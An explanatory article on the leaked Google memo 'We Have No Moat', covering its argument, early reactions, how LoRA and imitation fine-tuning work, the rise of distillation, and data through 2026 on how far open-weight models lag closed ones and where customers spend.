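# The Leaked Google Memo "We Have No Moat" and Its Role in Debates on AI Regulation

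## What did the memo say, and how did it become public?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google document that the software engineer Luke Sernau wrote in the spring of 2023. He argued that AI models which anyone can download were about to eliminate the lead held by Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The text became public on 4 May 2023. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to consider licensing powerful AI models. Critics linked the two events, saying that companies without a technical advantage want regulation to give them one. The memo has been part of arguments about AI regulation ever since, although Sernau didn't write about regulation in it.

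The memo's title borrows the term "moat" from the investor Warren Buffett. Daniel (2023) explains in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* that a profitable business is like a medieval castle, which needs a moat to keep attackers out. A company's moat can be low costs that come from its size, patents, a high cost of entry or a famous brand. In 1999 Buffett told readers of *Fortune* to look at a company's competitive advantage "and, above all, the durability of that advantage", so a lead that rivals can close in a year is not a moat.

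The memo's argument also depends on what it means for a model to be "open". A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the output is good, and the first training run, which produces the base model, costs by far the most. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for some purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, while the developer of a closed model keeps it and offers access only through its own product or a paid interface. Sernau wrote "open source" throughout. Strictly, that term also covers the training data and code, and the main model he discussed was open only because somebody had leaked it.

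### How the document got out

Sernau posted the document on an internal Google system in early April 2023, according to *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), the Bloomberg report that named him. Over the next few weeks his colleagues shared it thousands of times, an unnamed person told the reporters. Someone then put a copy on a public Discord server and gave the research firm SemiAnalysis permission to republish it.

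SemiAnalysis published the memo on 4 May. In a short preface to *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote that they had verified the memo's authenticity and had only changed the formatting and removed links to internal pages. They described it as one employee's opinion and added that "we do not agree with what is written below". They called the author a researcher, but his LinkedIn page listed him as a senior software engineer who had been at Google since March 2019, according to Baker City Herald's *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism* (2023).

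The memo's dates don't quite fit together. Sernau writes that it is "barely a month" since outsiders got hold of Meta's model at the beginning of March, which fits a date in early April, but the timeline at the end of the published text runs to 15 April. The leaked copy was probably a later revision, which Sernau or a colleague had kept adding to while the document circulated, though no source confirms this.

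The Decoder, an AI news site, suggested that Sernau may have written the memo as a reply to Jeff Dean, a head of AI research at Google, who had moved early in 2023 towards keeping more of that research inside the company. That would fit, since Sernau devotes a whole section to the futility of secrecy.

### Seven weeks in the spring of 2023

Sernau built his case on what happened after Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, but Meta had trained them for a relatively long time and they performed well for their size. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers and organisations it approved.

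That arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent (a file for peer-to-peer downloading) of the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Fortune (2023) quoted the magazine *Vice* as saying that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, but anybody could now experiment, and people did. Sernau ended the memo with a log of the results. These are its main entries after the leak:

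| Date in the memo | Release | What was new | Training cost in the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi | Ran on a hobbyist's miniature computer, too slowly for real use | none given |
| 13 March | Alpaca, from Stanford | Fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions; Eric Wang's cheaper version needed only hours on one graphics card | none given |
| 18 March | 4-bit LLaMA, by Georgi Gerganov | Stored each weight in 4 bits, which made the model fast enough to use on a MacBook's ordinary processor | none given |
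| 19 March | Vicuna, from several universities | Learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online | $300 |
| 25 March | GPT4All, from the company Nomic | Gathered several models, Vicuna among them, in one place | $100 |
| 28 March | GPT-3-style models from the company Cerebras | Started from scratch, without LLaMA's weights | none given |
| 3 April | Koala, from Berkeley | Faced ChatGPT in front of human judges | $100 |
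| 15 April | Open Assistant | Came with a free dataset for training chatbots on human preferences | none given |

The dollar figures cover only fine-tuning. Meta had already paid for the base model, which nobody in the table who spent $100 could have afforded. This makes Sernau's most famous comparison somewhat misleading, in which outsiders do with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggles to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

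Sernau's most striking evidence of how good these models were was a chart from Vicuna's makers, who had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to grade the answers of several chatbots. In *Leaked Google document*, Willison (2023) reports that, with ChatGPT at 100%, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's own chatbot, Bard, 93%. Sernau added labels putting two weeks between LLaMA and Alpaca and one week between Alpaca and Vicuna. The second label looks wrong, because the link under the chart leads to a Vicuna announcement dated 30 March, which makes the gap seventeen days, though that is still quick. The grading method is a bigger concern, and Sernau himself called it "suspect".

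Two later tests used human judges. In the Koala test, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau's heading for this result was that real humans can't tell the difference, but counting every tie in Koala's favour is generous, and he conceded in the same entry that ChatGPT was still slightly ahead. Open Assistant's model lost to ChatGPT by 48.3% to 51.7%.

### The argument, step by step

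Sernau wrote the memo as a call to action, with the conclusions first and the reasons scattered after them. In logical order the argument runs like this:

1. Capable weights are out. Since the LLaMA leak, anyone can experiment with a good base model.
2. Adapting them is cheap. Sernau relied here on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains two small matrices per adapted layer in place of the full one. An update cost about $100 for the popular model sizes and normally took less than a day, so one person with "a beefy laptop" could now do experiments that had once needed a major research organisation.
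3. Many people iterate faster than one firm. Outsiders build on each other's work and try many directions at once. Their improvements also stack: someone teaches the model to follow instructions, and others add dialogue or the use of tools. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch throws all such additions away.
4. Small models that improve quickly overtake large ones. After enough rounds of fine-tuning, the gains outweigh the handicap of having started small. "Giant models are slowing us down," Sernau wrote.
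5. Customers will not pay for a restricted model when a free one of comparable quality exists.
6. Google should therefore publish weights of its own, at least for small models, and own the platform on which everybody else builds, as it does with Chrome and Android. Meta had got there by accident. Outsiders were improving its architecture for nothing, and Meta was free to put their work into its products.

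Sernau thought it was too late for Google to keep its methods secret. Its researchers were steadily leaving for other companies, and he assumed those companies knew everything Google knew.

Some of the memo's claims were observations. In April 2023 the weights were in circulation, people were fine-tuning them for a few hundred dollars or less, and new releases came out every few days. Sernau's claims about small models overtaking large ones and about what customers will pay for were forecasts based on about six weeks of evidence, although he mostly wrote the first in the present tense. His boldest forecast was that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance.

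Sernau drew his forecasts from these observations by analogy with image generation. Many enthusiasts had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, with LoRA and built marketplaces and interfaces around it. OpenAI's closed model, Dall-E, attracted no such activity and, according to Sernau, became increasingly irrelevant. He saw the same ingredients in language models, but he was more cautious here than the memo's title suggests. He wrote that whether language models would go the same way "remains to be seen" and that Google's models still had "a slight edge" in quality.

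Nearly all of the memo's argument depends on its claim about small models. If large models stay clearly better than the free small ones, customers have a reason to keep paying for them.

In the text that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau neither proposes regulation as a replacement for the missing moat nor predicts that anyone will seek it. He mentions the law only in connection with licences such as LLaMA's, which he thought individuals could disregard because prosecuting them would be impractical. His remedy was to give models away. He was also sceptical of control in general. Google and OpenAI both restricted how people could use their models, but Sernau wrote that "this control is a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick a freely available model. By that reasoning, a rule that bound only Google and OpenAI would not achieve much either. In the Bloomberg report, Love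 and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called for regulation in the past, but they added this themselves as background.

### First reactions

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, posted a long, admiring summary on the day of publication. He thought the document looked real and that its analysis would hold up even if it were not. He repeated the praise in a live discussion that drew some 2,800 listeners, recorded in *No Moat* by the podcast Latent Space. But he also said there that people had been overrating the new models and that none of them quite matched GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.

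The podcast's hosts also took the memo seriously, but had more doubts. One, who goes by swyx, couldn't see why Google would panic when it had its users' calendars, email and documents. The other, Alessio Fanelli, said that Sernau had concentrated on getting the best model and neglected the product around it. Even a free model needs many expensive chips to serve a large public. Latent Space also passed on harsher comments, including an unnamed chief executive's complaint that Sernau did not seem to work in the AI parts of Google and that "software engineers don't understand moats".

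Emad Mostaque's objection was more awkward because he ran Stability AI, the company behind the image model that Sernau used as his precedent. Mostaque championed open models but held that closed ones would always outperform them, because a company with a closed model can take whatever the open community invents and add it to its own.

Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory whose work had gone into several of the open models, took a middle position. Its post of 5 May agreed that the big companies' technical moats were eroding, and added that they may always have been overstated, but it expected the moat of business and resources to last. The writer used ChatGPT regularly but still knew few people who searched with Bing, Microsoft's rival to Google. This seems the fairest of the early criticisms. Buffett's idea of a moat includes scale and brand as well as technology, so Google could keep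 its customers even if it lost all its technical secrets. Sernau's evidence was nearly all about technology.

Google did not comment on the content of the memo when Bloomberg asked. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, discussed it two months later in a podcast interview, The Verge's *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023). He said he thought the memo was real, but that Google engineers often write such documents and these were "just opinions". He had not read it in detail, but he disagreed with its conclusions. Google and DeepMind had produced many of the field's breakthroughs, and he expected them to produce the next ones. On safety, which Sernau had brushed aside, Hassabis said that people who could not build a powerful model could still misuse one that somebody else had released. He thought open models were acceptable for the time being because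 they were not yet very powerful, but said governments would later have to consider who should have access.

Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment and appears not to have discussed the memo in public since. He stayed at Google, at least for a while. *All Random Features Representations are Equivalent* (Sernau, Bonacina and Saurous, 2024), which covers a way to reduce the computation needed for the attention mechanism in language models, lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind.

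## Could cheap fine-tuning do what the memo claimed?

Fine-tuning a small model was about as cheap as Sernau said, and it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. It improved the model's knowledge and reasoning much less, and the comparisons he relied on were bad at detecting the difference. The smaller gains were due partly to LoRA itself and partly to limits on what a small model can learn from a better model's answers.

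### How LoRA works

A language model's weights form large tables, called weight matrices, which sit in layers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the computer has to keep several extra values in memory for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this:

1. Take a weight matrix W from the finished model and freeze it, so that training can't change it.
2. Put two thin matrices beside it. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, usually between 8 and 64. B starts out full of zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before.
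3. Train only A and B. For an input x, the layer now computes Wx + BAx.
4. At the end, add BA to W and store the sum as one matrix, which runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, keep A and B as a small separate file, called an adapter.

In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix holds 26.2 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA update to it holds 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920, which is 320 times fewer. Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 40 layers means training about 6.6 million numbers, roughly one for every 2,000 in the model. At two bytes per number, the trained numbers take up 13 megabytes and the model takes up 26 gigabytes. Sernau wrote that LoRA shrinks the update matrices by a factor of up to several thousand, which is right for the lowest ranks. At rank 1, the factor here would be 2,560.

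LoRA mostly saves memory. When Hu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, but training ran only 25% faster because LoRA still requires most of the calculation. It is cheap because it needs fewer graphics cards and because people use it on small datasets.

Fine-tuning with an adapter also does not reduce the cost of training the original model. An adapter is a set of adjustments to one particular model's weights and is useless without that model. Sernau pointed out that people could distribute adapters separately from LLaMA's weights, and so independently of Meta's licence. Anyone who wanted to use those adapters still needed LLaMA.

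### Do the updates add up?

A rank-8 update can change a layer's output in only eight independent directions out of 5,120. Sernau's answer, in the text that Patel and Ahmad published, was that fine-tunings are "stackable", and that the sum of several low-rank updates need not have a low rank itself.

Algebraically, low-rank updates can add up to a full-rank one, because the rank of a sum can be as high as the sum of the ranks. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites this rule as the inspiration for a family of methods. It would take at least 640 rank-8 updates to reach the matrix's full rank of 5,120. At Sernau's price of $100 each, those would cost $64,000, still a trivial sum for Google.

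But 640 is a minimum, because updates can overlap. He and colleagues note that ReLoRA, which repeatedly merges an update into the model and starts a fresh one, guarantees no minimum for the rank it achieves. Even a single adapter tends to leave much of its capacity unused. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) measured how evenly an update spreads over the directions open to it. On a small Qwen model, adapters with a nominal rank of 896 had an effective rank of about 361, and the share in use fell as the nominal rank rose. The adapters still fitted their training data better than a single run that updated the same matrices in full, so rank is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

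More fundamentally, ordinary fine-tuning already produces a full-rank update, so even perfect stacking would only give outsiders full fine-tuning in stages. They would still need data the model could learn from.

How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning depends on how much the model has to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code (a token is a word or part of one). On a test of short programming tasks, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% and the best LoRA run scored 22.4%. Full fine-tuning had nearly reached 22.4% with a fifth of the data. They found a similar gap in mathematics. When they trained on about 100,000 worked programming examples instead of raw code, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at a high rank of 256 but still trailed it at the more common ranks of 16 and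 64.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, reports more favourable results. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 on newer Llama and Qwen models, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers. The original recipe, which adapted only the attention matrices, did worse. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and gets a reward for right answers, even rank 1 was enough. Schulman and colleagues explain that this kind of training supplies little information. Each attempt yields about one bit, right or wrong, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million numbers to store them in.

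The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets. The hobbyists of 2023 mostly trained on small datasets, so LoRA suited their work. Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA disturbs a model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning does, which helps when people stack updates. But Sernau went further and wrote that outsiders could keep a model current "without ever having to pay the cost of a full run". Keeping a model current means teaching it large amounts of new material, which is where LoRA is weakest.

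### What LLaMA learned from ChatGPT

Within weeks of the leak, a group at Berkeley tested whether fine-tuning could close the gap with proprietary models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, cited the memo's publication as a source of the belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. The eight authors included everyone who had built Koala, one of Sernau's main examples, so they were hardly hostile to open models.

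"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports on models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The training data was about 87,000 examples drawn from conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. The paper describes ordinary fine-tuning and never mentions LoRA, so LoRA's low-rank updates probably don't explain the results.

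About 70 crowd workers then compared the answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. By the standards of spring 2023, this counted as matching ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues say the quality of the answers surprised them at first.

Then they ran tests with definite right answers, covering exam questions, factual questions and programming. Broad imitation of ChatGPT brought no improvement on any of them, however much data they added, and sometimes the scores fell. Larger base models did steadily better. So did models that had imitated ChatGPT on one narrow task. For this, the researchers had ChatGPT write some 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of a test called Natural Questions:

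| Score on Natural Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| After broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| After imitation on this kind of question only | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

Part of the drop in scores after broad imitation may be due to the format of the answers. The test requires a short, exact answer, and a model trained on chat conversations tends to reply conversationally. But that wouldn't explain why scores on multiple-choice exam questions didn't rise.

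Gudibande and colleagues think that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the first training run, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to draw on that knowledge. The imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the data a base model learns from. On this view, fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers could teach it to answer like ChatGPT but couldn't give it facts that only ChatGPT had learned.

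### Why Vicuna and Koala looked so good

The crowd workers were mostly responding to style. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA produced a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. With the most imitation data, this rose to 81%, close to the 83% that ChatGPT scored when asked a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain a reinforcement learning method with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout. A crowd worker who earns about $15 an hour and doesn't know the subject has little chance of noticing the errors.

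The Koala comparison had the same weakness, since it also relied on people's preferences. GPT-4, rather than people, judged Vicuna, but when Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Vicuna's 92% compares the scores given to its answers with those given to ChatGPT's, so it doesn't mean that Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's ability.

Sernau could reply that customers don't check answers closely either, and that if they can't tell two chatbots apart, perhaps they won't pay for the better one. This is plausible for casual questions, where a fluent answer may be all that anybody wants, but much less convincing for work. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will eventually discover that its facts are wrong. Programmers will notice a wrong answer as soon as their code fails, but the human comparison didn't include programming questions,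 because the researchers had removed them on the grounds that crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded from the experiment that a company can protect its lead by training a better base model. But if two groups have equally good base models, they found, either can easily copy the other's style and behaviour. A company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model on its own data is therefore easy to imitate, so Sernau was right that this part of the business had no moat.

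### Distillation since 2023

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that, with the methods of the time, closing the gap between open and closed models would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or more capable base models. Developers of open-weight models have since acquired both, and imitation, now usually called distillation, works far better than it did then.

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for that, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). The word now means training on a stronger model's outputs. Sernau himself advised Google to invest in "more aggressive forms of distillation" when a new design made it impossible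 to reuse old weights.

The most valuable outputs come from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3% on school-level word problems after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the written-out reasoning of closed models. On harder competition problems, the same reasoning helped much less, with scores of 12% to 16% compared with 11% for bare answers.

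Results are much better with a strong base model and plenty of data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for Qwen models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese reasoning model. On competition mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 94%, compared with R1's 97%. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84%, though it is half the size of the Llama model that stayed below 17%. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Qwen's developers had already trained the base model on a lot of mathematics. The small version did much worse on graduate-level science questions, scoring 34% to R1's 72%.

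The datasets have also grown. A 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model, used for comparison in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), was trained on 30 million examples of R1's output, over 300 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues had collected.

How much the best open-weight models owe to distillation is disputed. On 23 February 2026, according to Fudan University (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to matter. Moonshot and MiniMax accounted for nearly all the rest, and he estimated that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. He still didn't consider it a crucial factor.

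His main reason is that reinforcement learning now accounts for a large part of a leading model's ability, and it requires a model to learn from its own attempts, for which another model's answers are no substitute. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes distillation as a way to get a model started in a new field, with a long and difficult process still to follow. He expects its contribution to keep shrinking. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on another model's reasoning, and that this worked, though less efficiently. Zyphra also distils from other companies' models, so Beren has a stake in the question.

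Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* takes the opposite view, that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models, especially for reasoning. It cites Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, some about how to avoid detection. Those papers are good evidence that people are trying hard to copy American models, but weaker evidence of how much copying improves the best Chinese ones.

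Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a similar level of capability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less, which is about the disadvantage that many Chinese and open-weight developers face. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is thin, and some of it comes from benchmarks on which distilled models tend to look better than they are. But even the low end of the estimate would save a lot of computing power, mostly for companies that are behind.

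This partly vindicates Sernau, since a company that sells access to its best model also helps its rivals catch up. But it isn't the cheap route he described. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times the size of the models Sernau expected outsiders to win with.

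## Have open-weight models removed the leading companies' advantage?

Open-weight models have not removed the leading companies' advantage so far. The best ones have stayed a few months behind the best closed models since 2024. That is close enough to win a large share of the work and push prices down, but customers still spend most of their money on closed models. The companies that got this close did so by training very large models, the approach Sernau expected to lose.

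| What Sernau expected or advised | The record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in quality is closing quickly | The best open-weight model is about three months behind on broad tests, much as in mid-2024 | Partly right |
| Small models overtake large ones | Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters | Wrong |
| Customers won't pay for a closed model if a comparable free one exists | Closed models take over 70% of spending even on a marketplace where switching is easy | Wrong so far |
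| Meta is the winner | Chinese developers overtook Meta's open models, and Meta released a closed one in April 2026 | Wrong |
| Open alternatives eclipse OpenAI unless it changes its stance | OpenAI published some weights in 2025 but kept its best models closed, and still leads most open developers | Wrong so far |
| Google should publish weights, at least for small models | Google publishes the small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed | Google did this |

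In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, writes that Google built its open-weight Gemma models from the same research as Gemini, its flagship. Taboga compares such releases to the response of software companies to open source in the 1990s, when they gave away one layer and earned money from the services around it. Sernau made a similar point about Chrome and Android. But a company can release an open model and still keep a stronger one closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model that scores 150.

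Meta led in open-weight models for a while. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the memo, calls Meta's Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. DeepSeek overtook Meta in December 2024 with its V3 model, and Llama 4 disappointed the following spring. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. By December the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. Sernau had expected Meta to profit because outsiders were building on its architecture, but the developers who overtook it trained their own base models.

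### How far behind are they?

The usual way to measure the capability lag is to take the best open-weight model on some date and look back for the first closed model that scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the earlier Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model, so measuring the lag on release day makes open models look closer to closed ones than measuring it later does.

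Those release-day figures show no clear trend. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Dborin had forecast in *Prediction* that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026, the same day Raschka measured a lag of three months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. Its test for catching up favors open-weight models. Because benchmark scores are partly luck, Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from resampled scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright would increase the four-month lag to six. Since the choice of rule can change the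 result by two months, the rise from three to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

Estimates of how long DeepSeek took to match OpenAI depend on what counts as catching up. Raschka's 130 days run from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to the release of DeepSeek-R1. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of tests, on which R1 was still 12 points behind OpenAI. They counted DeepSeek as having caught up only with its improved version of May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months.

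Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless think open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open developers took to match the closed model that began each one. The delay fell from 8.5 months for reasoning models to 4.8 months for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The figure for agents is the time from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. The researchers conclude that the delay halves with every era.

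Three eras are a small basis for a trend, and the latest figure depends on a judgement about when the era began. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open developers took six months to match it. Matching the model that opened an era is also easier than matching the best one on sale. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 appeared.

The choice of test matters at least as much. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Both lags were shortest around R1's release and have grown since. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more. But some of the difference may come from how the secret tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers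 often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores.

Open models also do worse in some specialities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

All these figures count from the day a closed model goes on sale, when its developer may already have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues point out that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and OpenAI's release of it.

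Open models seem to lag the leading closed models by three to six months in general ability on public tests, and by longer on specialised or unfamiliar work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* is more pessimistic, saying that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. Everyday experience may support the longer estimates. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, yet Cloutier and colleagues say their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

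### Who closed the gap

Well-funded companies, most of them Chinese, made the progress that Sernau had expected to come in large part from individuals with laptops. Kimi K3 wouldn't fit on any laptop, because its parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, the compression used to run LLaMA on a MacBook in 2023.

DeepSeek is the strongest example of cheap training. Taboga puts the cost at about $5.6 million for the base model behind R1 and $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed, compared with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1. Most of DeepSeek's cost figures are self-reported, the base model figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and later analysts have questioned the company's claims. Even if the $5.6 million figure is accurate, it is more than 50,000 times the $100 that Sernau made famous.

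Coming close to a leading model does seem to take much less computation than developing it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. By then, Moonshot had better methods, and possibly the outputs of better models, to use.

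Sernau was right that small models would improve quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance the best models had reached a year or less earlier. But the large models also kept improving, so the small ones never overtook them.

### Where the money goes

The most detailed public data on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 70% of OpenRouter's paid tokens in October 2026, up from 32% in January. In October, a million tokens cost an average of $0.084 from an open-weight model and $0.52 from a closed one.

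For every million tokens, customers spent an average of $0.059 on open-weight models (0.70 × $0.084) and $0.156 on closed ones (0.30 × $0.52). Closed models therefore accounted for about 73% of the $0.215 total. Nicolas gives 72%, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

The same calculation for January, when the average prices were $0.28 and $1.21, gives closed models about 90% of spending. Their share of both spending and tokens fell considerably over the next nine months, but the market grew extremely fast. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts October's traffic at 790 trillion tokens, nearly 25 times January's. If paid traffic grew at the same rate, spending on closed models rose almost fivefold, while spending on open-weight models rose about sixteenfold.

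Taboga found a similar pattern over a longer period. The share of OpenRouter's tokens processed by four American companies' closed models fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, but the number of tokens those models processed each week rose nearly fortyfold.

OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Its users are mostly developers, who can switch models easily and have good reason to look for a low price. The data leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and the contracts that large companies sign directly with model developers. Spending on OpenRouter is also small. Even if customers had paid for all of October's 790 trillion tokens, the bill would have been about $170 million at the average prices above. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Nicolas takes from the company's filing for its share offering, was $33.2 billion, or about $3.7 billion a month.

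Other evidence is mixed. Open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August on a similar service run by Vercel (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface at the end of March. But Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86% of what companies spend on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. Lambert, who runs a website that collects measurements of open-model adoption, describes all the available ones as "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

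If closed models had already become commodities, their makers would be earning thin margins. Nicolas reads the amended filing of 17 November as showing that Anthropic had direct costs of $4.8 billion on that $33.2 billion of revenue, a gross margin of about 85%. One analyst also counted fees paid to cloud partners and the cost of computing for free users, and got roughly 65%. Both figures are far above commodity margins. But gross margin normally excludes research, and companies usually count the training of new models as research, so a company with a high gross margin can still lose money if it has to train a better model every few months.

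### Can a lead of a few months be a moat?

Those who argue that models are becoming commodities start with prices. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Companies selling closed models have had to lower their prices too, and the average price of closed models on OpenRouter fell by 57% between January and October 2026. Some customers have stopped using closed models altogether. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

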